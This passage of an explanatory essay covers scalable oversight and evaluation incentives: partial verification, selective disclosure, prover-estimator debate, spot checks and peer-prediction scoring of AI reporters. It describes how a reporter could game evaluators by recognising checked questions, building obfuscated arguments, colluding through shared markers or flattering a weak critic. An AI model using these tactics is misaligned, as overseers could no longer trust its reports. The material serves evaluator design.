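Whether this works depends on how the candidate's reward rises with the two skills. Let V(x,y) be the reward for being believed to have skills x and y, with V(0,0) = 0, and suppose a candidate caught lying gets nothing. A candidate with no coding skill who claims to have both escapes detection if the firm tests mathematics. To deter this lie, the probability P of a mathematics test has to satisfy P × V(x,y) ≤ V(x,0). The opposite lie requires (1 − P) × V(x,y) ≤ V(0,y). Adding the two conditions gives

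V(x,y) ≤ V(x,0) + V(0,y).

Carroll and Egorov prove that the firm can learn everything exactly when this condition holds for all skill levels. It holds if the reward depends on the sum of the skills or on the better skill, but fails if the reward depends on the weaker skill, because a candidate with only one skill then gains too much by claiming both.

With more than two dimensions the full condition is more complicated, but an evaluator can never learn everything if some combination of dimensions earns more than its parts would earn separately. This rules out many uses in oversight. For example, if an evaluator approves a plan only when all ten of its parts are sound, a sound part earns nothing on its own. If only one part is flawed, checking one part at random would detect the flaw only 10% of the time.

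Partial checks can still improve such decisions. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who must accept or reject a speaker's request and can check only one of its two aspects. In their main example, each aspect is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The speaker always wants the request accepted, but the listener wants to accept it only if the two values add up to at least 1.

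A listener who ignores the speaker can check one aspect and accept if its value is at least 1/2, but will be wrong 25% of the time. If the speaker chooses which aspect to show and the listener accepts if its value is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to 16.7%. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. The natural way to imitate Carroll and Egorov's method is to ask for both values and check one at random, but here that does no better than ignoring the speaker.

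The lower limit on errors comes from comparing three speakers. One has two good aspects and should be accepted. The other two should be rejected because each has only one of those good aspects, a different one in each case. Whichever aspect the listener checks after a claim that both are good, one of the undeserving speakers could make the same claim and pass. The error probabilities for the three speakers therefore add up to at least 1.

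Random checks help in other cases. Suppose there are three aspects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the listener wants to accept if at least two are good. The speaker claims that two particular aspects are good, and the listener checks one of them at random. Only speakers with exactly one good aspect can mislead the listener, and they succeed half the time, so the error rate is 18.75%. Without randomness, the lowest possible error rate is 25%.

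*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) found that outcomes in laboratory games based on this model differed significantly depending on whether the sender or the receiver chose what to verify.

### What silence reveals

A reporter that can prove its results can also choose which ones to show. If the evaluator knows that the reporter has a result and could show it without effort or expense, the reporter gains nothing by withholding it. Suppose a model's test result is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and its developer wants the evaluator's estimate to be as high as possible. If nobody disclosed anything, the evaluator would assume 0.5, so every developer with a better result would disclose it. The evaluator would then assume 0.25 for any undisclosed result, so developers with results above 0.25 would disclose too. Economists call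 this process unravelling, and it continues until developers disclose even mediocre results.

Unravelling stops early if silence has an innocent explanation. Suppose half of developers have no test result, and the evaluator can't tell which ones. Developers with results below 0.41 then keep quiet, because the evaluator's estimate for silent developers is 0.41. If only 10% have no result, those with results below 0.24 keep quiet. Unravelling also stops early if disclosure itself lowers a developer's payoff. If every developer has a result and disclosing it lowers their payoff by 0.1, developers with results below 0.2 keep quiet.

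Likewise, an evaluator can treat a skipped question as a sign of difficulty if it sees the skip and knows the reporter looked at the question, but not if it receives only the answered questions. Requiring developers to report every test they start therefore makes selective disclosure harder, even if the evaluator can't repeat the tests.

*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender that addresses a public whose members can check its claims at a cost. When that cost falls, the sender's best public report reveals less. The paper contrasts this result with the usual prediction for a single receiver and a sender that can fully commit to its policy.

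### Is the best of many results good evidence?

A reporter that chooses its best results can even help the evaluator, if everybody knows it did so. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large sample with the same number of random ones. It finds that selection makes the data more useful when errors follow a bell curve, but always makes them less useful for another class of distributions.

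Suppose a test measures a model's ability with a bell-curve error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score from ten such tests is on average 1.54 too high. An evaluator that knows there were ten tests can subtract 1.54, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of only 0.59. The highest of ten values varies less than a single random value because a bell curve falls off quickly at its upper end.

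Now suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, so they are never negative, usually small and occasionally very large. The best of ten results then often has an unusually large error. Even after the evaluator subtracts the average error of such a result, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.24, so the evaluator would learn more from a single random test.

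When the data measure a quantity plus noise, whether selection helps or hurts depends on the noise's reverse hazard rate, which is its density at a value divided by the probability that it is no higher than that value. Selection helps if the logarithm of this rate is concave, as it is for normally distributed noise, and hurts if the logarithm is convex, as it is for exponential noise.

The benefit depends on knowing how much selection took place. An evaluator that mistakes the best of ten bell-curve results for a random one overestimates the model's ability by 1.54 standard deviations on average. Language models can generate ten answers as easily as one, so the number of attempts is an essential part of the evidence.

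### Asking the reporter how to measure it

The party being evaluated may know of useful questions or measurements that the evaluator doesn't. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) examines when that party has an incentive to reveal a useful metric. In the paper's model, a client pays a contractor to complete a task, and only the contractor knows what the task costs. The contractor can tell the client about a cost-related metric that the client didn't know existed. After that, the contractor can't falsify the metric or withhold it for particular tasks.

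Suppose the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the task is worth 150 to the client. The client makes the offer that is best for itself, and the contractor accepts if the offer covers the cost:

| Metric the contractor reveals | Client's offer | Contractor's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 for every task | 28.1 |
| Whether the cost is above 75 | 100 if it is, 75 if not | 31.3 |
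| Whether the cost is below 25 | 25 if it is, 87.5 if not | 22.7 |

The client benefits from either metric, but the contractor wants to reveal only the one that identifies the most expensive tasks. Revealing that metric lets the contractor accept tasks it would otherwise refuse. Revealing the other metric would eliminate its large profits on cheap tasks. Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally, under conditions on the distribution of costs and on the value of the task.

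They also show that the contractor sometimes does best to reveal a metric with random noise added. In some of these cases, the contractor would otherwise reveal nothing, so both sides gain from the noise. An evaluator that insists on exact measurements may therefore receive no measurements.

One motivation Wang and colleagues mention is the evaluation of AI systems, in which the systems' developers often take part. Their result suggests that developers will readily explain what makes a task harder than it looks, but evaluators will have to discover for themselves what makes a task easy.

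### Choosing how to split an argument

In debate, a proposed method of AI oversight, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. The full argument may be far too long for the person to check, or even for the systems to write out. In recursive debate, one system splits its claim into smaller claims, its opponent chooses one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the person to judge. The person checks only a tiny part of the argument, but an opponent that knows where the error is can find it by choosing which claims to dispute.

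The system that makes the claim can cheat by choosing how to split it. After testing debates with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose the argument has 100 necessary steps and exactly one is wrong. If neither debater can tell which one, the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still have no better option than to dispute a step at random, which finds the error 1% of the time. This is the hard case in Carroll and Egorov's analysis, because the claim is worth something only if every part is sound.

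Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

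In the argument with 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent with one error somewhere, and so with a false conclusion. To win, the prover would have to find a step where 99% is clearly wrong, which it can't do if it can't locate the error either. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, as long as it gives probabilities that the prover can't exploit.

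Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. An honest prover also wins if it can split its claim into smaller claims that it can settle and if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have large effects on the conclusion. A correct argument with 100 necessary steps is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% puts the conclusion in doubt. The protocol therefore rejects it, just as it would reject a version with a hidden error. The protocol could accept a claim that a program works if the claim is supported by 100 tests, any 90 of which would be convincing.

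Stability limits how useful the protocol is, but the guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on it. An early version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, since corrected. The guarantee does assume that the estimator can adapt to whatever strategy the prover has settled on. In training, the estimator would have to keep up with a prover that is also changing.

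### Recognising the questions that count

If a reporter can recognise which questions the evaluator will check, it doesn't need to influence the choice. It can answer those questions carefully and answer the others however it likes.

The spot checks of Gao and colleagues show how much this matters. In the photograph example, looking was just worthwhile when the evaluator checked 10% of the photographs. Now suppose the reporter has a rough way to tell the checked photographs apart, which flags 80% of those the evaluator will check and 20% of the others. An unflagged photograph has only a 2.7% chance of being checked, so the reporter looks at the flagged ones and guesses the rest. To make it look at everything, the evaluator has to raise the checking rate:

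| Share of checked photographs flagged | Share of other photographs flagged | Checking rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 100% | 0% | No rate below 100% is enough |

Any difference in wording, format or subject between test questions and ordinary ones can make the checks less effective, even if the reporter isn't certain whether a particular photograph is a test.

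The evaluator can prevent this by collecting all the answers before choosing at random which ones to check. The reporter then can't recognise the checked questions while answering, because they are ordinary questions that haven't been chosen yet. Shnayder and colleagues recommend the same precaution for hiding which questions will be used for the deduction.

It works only if the evaluator can establish the truth about whichever questions it draws. If it can check only questions that people know how to answer, a reporter that recognises those questions can answer the others falsely without being caught. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described would pass every such check, because its answers differ from an honest reporter's only where people would be fooled.

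## What if the score is only an estimate?

The data processing inequality compares true amounts of information, but an evaluator can only estimate them from the reports. A distortion that lowers the true information may still raise the estimate. The reporter then gets a higher score by distorting its reports, even if it has no side information and no influence over its peers, its evaluator or the questions.

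Suppose two viewers judge 1,000 photographs, and the evaluator treats the frequencies it observes as the true ones. Honest yes/no answers that agree 80% of the time score about 0.28 bits. If one viewer adds a long random number to each answer, none of that viewer's reports repeats. Each report then appears with exactly one answer from the other viewer and seems to predict it perfectly. The estimate rises to a full bit, although the random numbers have nothing to do with the photographs.

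### Payments that are correct on average

An evaluator can avoid this error with an unbiased score, which may be wrong for a particular batch of questions but equals the true measure on average. A reporter that maximizes its average score then has the same incentives as if the evaluator knew the true measure.

Few measures allow such a payment. If the payment uses d questions, the probability of any sequence of answers is a product of d entries from the joint distribution. The average payment is the sum of these products, each multiplied by what the evaluator pays for that sequence, so it is a polynomial of degree at most d in those entries. Shannon information contains logarithms and TVD information contains absolute values, so neither is a polynomial, and no payment based on a fixed number of questions averages exactly to either.

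For yes/no answers, TVD information is twice the absolute value of the table's determinant. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment averages to twice the determinant, which is a polynomial, so two questions are enough for an unbiased estimate. But the determinant changes sign when a peer swaps labels, so honesty isn't the best reply to that peer. Kong's determinant payment averages to a fixed multiple of the squared determinant, which is also a polynomial but is never negative.

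The squared determinant also obeys the data processing inequality. A garbling can be written as a table of how often it turns each signal into each report. The determinant of the reports is the determinant of the signals times that of the garbling, which always lies between −1 and 1. If a reporter flips a random quarter of its answers, the garbling's determinant is 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.5, so the average pay falls to a quarter of its honest level. If the reporter swaps the labels, the garbling's determinant is −1 and the pay stays the same.

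With n possible answers, the determinant is a sum of products of n entries and its square is a sum of products of 2n entries, so the payment requires 2n questions. Kong's scheme was the first to make honesty a dominant strategy with a finite number of questions and no prior knowledge of the signals, provided that reporters use the same rule to answer every question. Earlier schemes needed infinitely many questions because they had to learn from the reports how the signals were related.

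### The limits of exact payments

Suppose reporters can also say "unsure". Out of 18 photographs, their answers pair up as follows on average:

| | Peer says yes | Peer says no | Peer says unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter says yes | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reporter says no | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Reporter says unsure | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The answers are dependent, with 0.11 in TVD information and 0.084 bits in Shannon information. But the "unsure" row is the average of the other two, which makes the determinant zero. Honest reporters therefore earn nothing on average, the same as reporters that say yes to everything. The numbers come from Kong's *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, and the labels are added here. The pattern is plausible because an unsure viewer may well expect something halfway between what the other two expect.

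No other exact payment would do better. Kong considers every measure that is zero for independent reports, obeys the inequality and has an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of questions. When both reporters have the same n possible answers, any such measure is the squared determinant multiplied by another polynomial, so it must also be zero for this table. It also follows that 2n questions are necessary as well as sufficient, or 4 for yes/no answers and 10 for five-star ratings.

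Even when the determinant isn't zero, payments become very rare. With n possible answers and 2n questions, a reporter is paid only if each answer occurs exactly once in each half of the batch. Two reporters that always agree on five equally common ratings would meet this condition in about one batch in 680.

If the two reporters have different numbers of possible answers, the one with more always has an average payment of zero. Suppose the reporter can say yes, no or unsure, while its peer can say only yes or no. The proof begins with a reporter that never says "unsure":

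1. If the reporter relabels a random share of its "yes" answers as "unsure", merging the two labels would undo the change, so the score stays the same.
2. Shifting a few more answers between these labels can't lower the score, since merging would again restore the original table. The score is therefore at a minimum, and a smooth measure is level there.
3. The same holds for "no". Kong shows that the reporter could then turn its "no" answers into "yes" little by little without changing its score. It ends up saying yes to everything, which must score zero. So any table with an unused answer scores zero.
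4. Every table with three answers on one side and two on the other is a garbling of one in which the reporter knows the peer's answer exactly and needs only two labels. That table has an unused answer and scores zero, so its garblings do too.

Shannon information escapes this argument because it isn't smooth at the point where an answer's frequency reaches zero.

An evaluator that compares five-star ratings with yes/no verdicts can't avoid the result by merging the ratings into two groups, because for some distributions of signals the reporter could then gain by sorting its ratings into the groups differently.

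Kong also offers a weaker guarantee that needs only four questions, however many answers each side has. The average payment is the sum of the squared gaps between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals. It is positive whenever the answers are dependent, including in the "unsure" example. A reporter can't gain by relabelling its answers, ignoring its signal or mixing these two strategies at random, but it can sometimes gain by merging answers. In Kong's counterexample, two of a reporter's three answers imply the same thing about the peer, and using one label for both raises its average pay from 1/12 to 1/9. This happens because merging the answers adds their gaps together, and squaring gives larger gaps more weight.

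*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) shows which measures qualify for yes/no answers, depending on the number of questions. With three or fewer questions, the only measure that qualifies is zero everywhere. With four or five, the squared determinant is the only one, apart from rescaling. With six or more, there are others.

Aznag and colleagues also improve the payment. With four photographs, honest viewers earn an average of 0.09 from Kong's payment, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Part of this variation comes from how the evaluator happens to divide the photographs into two pairs. Averaging over all three possible divisions lowers the standard deviation to 0.25, and they prove that no other unbiased payment based on four questions has lower variance.

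An evaluator can do more if the number of questions is random. Aznag and colleagues describe a payment based on the quadratic scoring rule that needs fewer than three questions on average, though a particular case may need many more. It works for any number of possible answers, and the average payment falls whenever a garbling changes what the reports imply about the peer. Honest reporters in the "unsure" example would therefore earn something.

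All these exact payments suit multiple-choice questions. Free text has so many possible answers that an evaluator could never ask 2n questions.

### Reporters that don't care about the average

A payment that is correct on average makes honesty the best strategy only for a reporter whose benefit rises in proportion to its pay. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of reporters who don't fit this condition: workers who receive a bonus for passing a threshold and students who care about their letter grade. A model in training may not fit it either. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, only the order of the scores mattered, not the size of the difference.

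Some schemes pay more for agreement on rare answers. Suppose each viewer finds 20% of the photographs violent, and the evaluator pays 1/0.2 = 5 for agreement on "yes" and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for agreement on "no". If two honest viewers both say yes to 12% of the photographs and both say no to 72%, each earns an average of 1.50 per photograph. A reporter that always says yes, paired with an honest viewer, averages 1.00. But it receives the top payment of 5 on 20% of the photographs, while an honest reporter receives it on 12%. A reporter that values only top payments will therefore say yes every time.

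To rule this out, honest reporting would have to be at least as likely as any other strategy to reach each possible threshold. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues found no existing scheme that achieves this without strong assumptions about the signals. One repair is to turn the score into a reporter's chance of winning a fixed prize. With only two outcomes, every reporter that wants the prize will try to maximise its chance of winning, which depends on the average score.

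The drawback is that luck then affects pay more. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues measure this with a scheme's sensitivity, which is the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. Suppose an evaluator splits 100 photographs into 50 pairs and calculates Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for each pair. The average of the 50 payments has a sensitivity of 3.3 for a reporter that looks at every photograph. If the evaluator instead holds one lottery based on that average, honest viewers win 65% of the time and guessers 50%, and the sensitivity drops to 0.31. Holding a separate lottery for each pair and averaging the results raises it to 2.2.

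For yes/no answers, the paper proposes a scheme that rewards simple agreement but fixes the share of each answer in advance. If the share is one half and a reporter says yes to 70 of 100 photographs, the evaluator changes a random 20 of those answers to no. The reporter then gains nothing by overusing the more popular answer. This makes honesty the best strategy for every threshold as long as the two reporters' signals are positively related. With more than two possible answers, the guarantee covers only the average score. All the paper's results also assume an honest peer, so they are weaker than dominant truthfulness in that respect.

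### How much information can an evaluator certify?

A cautious evaluator might pay only for information that it can certify, meaning that it is confident the true amount is at least that large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that this severely limits payments for Shannon information. Suppose a method produces a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the reports. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, the bound will then almost never exceed

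2 ln N + 5

nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

Robertson and Koyejo extended the argument to other measures, including TVD information. Their theorem covers methods that look only at how often each pair of reports occurs, ignoring what the reports mean. The proof compares the true distribution with a simpler one. The simpler distribution keeps the kN² most common pairs of reports, where k is a number that sets how often the result may fail, and replaces all the rarer pairs with kN² equally likely ones. In a sample of N pairs, the rare ones hardly ever occur twice under either distribution, so the evaluator can't tell which distribution it is sampling. It therefore can't certify more information than the simpler distribution could contain. That distribution has only 2kN² possible pairs, which gives these ceilings:

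| Measure | Ceiling | With N = 1,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon information | ln(2kN²) | 16.8 nats, or 24.3 bits |
| TVD information | 1 − 1/(2kN²) | 0.99999995 |

For a bound that is correct 99% of the time, the ceilings in the last column hold in at least 89% of samples.

Two detailed summaries of one article could easily share more than 24 bits. If they shared 100, the evaluator would need about 250 trillion samples to certify them all. With 1,000 samples, a reporter could discard three quarters of those 100 bits without lowering the ceiling on its certified score.

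The comparison makes TVD information look better than it is. Its ceiling is high because the measure can't exceed 1, and it approaches 1 quickly. If two reports share only one of M equally likely facts, their TVD information is 1 − 1/M. At 10 bits (M = 1,024) that is already 0.999, so sharing 10 bits scores almost the same as sharing 100.

There may also be no method that reaches the ceiling. The real advantage of TVD information is that it can be estimated by counting a critic's successes and failures. If a critic correctly labels 95% of 1,000 real pairs and 95% of 1,000 shuffled ones, the estimate is 0.90. A standard bound on sampling error then gives the evaluator 99% confidence that the true TVD information is at least 0.83.

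Language models can produce larger estimates of Shannon information because they use prior knowledge of language. McAllester and Stratos recommend a method of this kind, which estimates the uncertainty about one text with and without the other and takes the difference. It can give realistic values for large amounts of information, but it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. The critic of Qiu and colleagues works in a similar way, so its score can be too high. If the critic predicts a peer's answer poorly without the report, a report that reveals only the usual style of the answers will seem informative. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by showing the critic earlier answers first.

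### What altered text does to a critic

Robertson and Koyejo tested how well several scores withstand changes that leave a text's meaning intact. They altered summaries of Reddit stories in four ways, involving letter case, formatting, padding and inserted markers. Their measures were again Cohen's d and the success rate in single comparisons, where chance would give 0.5:

| Scoring method | Average change in score | Cohen's d before | Average change in Cohen's d | Single comparisons, before → after |
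|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same source?" critic | +0.07 | 7.23 | −1.48 | 0.77 → 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Shannon information from word probabilities | +0.21 | 2.52 | −2.05 | 0.69 → 0.55 to 0.62 |
| How well one report predicts another | +0.32 | 3.76 | −0.19 | 0.64 → 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Judge with the source | −0.13 | 2.70 | −0.77 | 0.66 → 0.54 to 0.67 |

All three information scores rose on average but distinguished good reports from bad ones less well. An evaluator looking only at the average score would have concluded that the reports had improved. In the worst case, inserted markers lowered the Cohen's d of the Shannon estimate by 3.44, so problematic reporters scored higher on average than good-faith ones.

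There are probably two reasons for this. The first is that some of the changes inserted markers that depended on the context, so reports on the same story could share a marker. A shared marker raises the true mutual information between the reports whether or not they are accurate, so even a perfect critic would reward it. These markers work like the file numbers that let reporters agree without looking at the photographs.

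Changing the letter case by a fixed rule is different because it adds no information about the story, yet it raised the "same source?" score by 0.07. Apart from sampling error, that score can't exceed the true TVD information, so the score for the original summaries must have been too low, and the change reduced the shortfall. Adding the same padding to every text raised the Shannon estimate, which has no such limit, by 0.20. A critic's score therefore depends on regularities in the text as well as its content, and a pattern that all reports share can hide the differences the evaluator wants to measure.

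The "same source?" critic still did better than the other methods in single comparisons after every change. But these changes, too, were fixed in advance, so the test did not cover reporters that optimise for overlap with their peers. Robertson and Koyejo point out that capping the score limits how much such a reporter could gain but doesn't stop it from outscoring an honest one. They suggest that evaluators may need better critics, task-specific rules or separate quality checks.

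### Information that a critic can use

More samples would not remove every difference between a critic's score and the true measure, because Shannon information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for readers with limited abilities. They start with a set V of prediction rules that the reader can apply. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average logarithmic loss that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y without help, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest when it can also see X. The usable information is the difference:

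I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon information. If V is smaller, processing the data can increase usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains the same Shannon information as the original for anyone with enough computing power to break the code. It has almost no usable information for an ordinary reader, so decrypting it creates usable information for that reader.

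The data processing inequality still holds for any processing the critic could do itself, because the critic could apply that processing to the original report before making its prediction and do at least as well as it would with the processed report. The inequality can fail when the critic can't do the processing.

Suppose a reporter writes an honest technical description of each photograph, from which an expert could guess the peer's yes/no answer 80% of the time. A weak critic guesses correctly only 60% of the time, which gives it 0.029 usable bits. If the reporter replaces the description with a crude one-word verdict that matches the peer 70% of the time, the critic gets 0.119 bits. The reporter has discarded more than half of the 0.278 bits in its description and quadrupled its score. This incentive is good for some purposes because it rewards clear writing, but it also rewards reporters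 for leaving out anything the critic can't follow, even if a person would need it.

In return, the evaluator gets a quantity it can measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues prove that an estimate from N samples is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√N, as long as the set of prediction rules isn't too rich and their losses are bounded. This guarantee assumes the evaluator finds the best rule in the set, which it can't be sure of when the rules are large neural networks.

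*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) shows that other basic rules of information theory also fail for observers with limited computing power. One is that the total information in two items doesn't depend on which comes first. Language models, for example, predict English text better from left to right than from right to left. The first section's proof of the data processing inequality relies on this rule.

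*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives an extreme case. It compares a random string of bits with a version scrambled by a one-way permutation, a one-to-one rule that is easy to apply but infeasible to reverse. Some functions appear to have this property, though none has been proven to. Each string determines the other, so both contain the same information, and by Blackwell's theorem they are equally useful to any decision-maker with unlimited computing power. Suppose the task is to say whether a randomly chosen group of the original bits contains an odd number of ones. This is easy with the original string, but if one-way permutations exist, no efficient method using the scrambled string does noticeably better than guessing.

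This makes the problem of swapped labels much worse. Scrambling answers this way would lose no Shannon information, but the evaluator couldn't recover the meaning even if it knew the rule. A critic with limited computing power would give such a report a low score, so the usable measure is the better guide here.

Usable information can also be used to measure whether texts are changing to suit machine readers. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) studies changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making people's decisions noticeably harder. It connects this to Bayesian persuasion by replacing the perfectly rational evaluator with one that can use only certain prediction rules. In the paper's theorem, the presentation that maximises usable information also gives this evaluator its best achievable payoff. But the theorem assumes that both sides earn the same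 logarithmic score for predicting the decision the sender wants, so it doesn't cover a reporter that gains from approvals at the evaluator's expense.

Frey and Ethayarajh's evidence comes from more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. GPT-5-mini chose products, and they fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict those choices with and without the text of the listing. In listings created after the release of ChatGPT, the text contained 0.143 bits more usable information about the choice, over 40% of the largest possible increase. They found no such rise in a comparison set of regulated texts, and the spread of AI-assisted writing did not explain the result. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use.

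The data can't show whether sellers did this deliberately, by imitating successful listings, or by accident. More usable information also doesn't mean the model selected more products, because a listing can make a rejection easier to predict too. But if sellers' texts can change this way without direct training against the model, reporters trained on a critic's score could change much more, and the people who read their reports might not notice.
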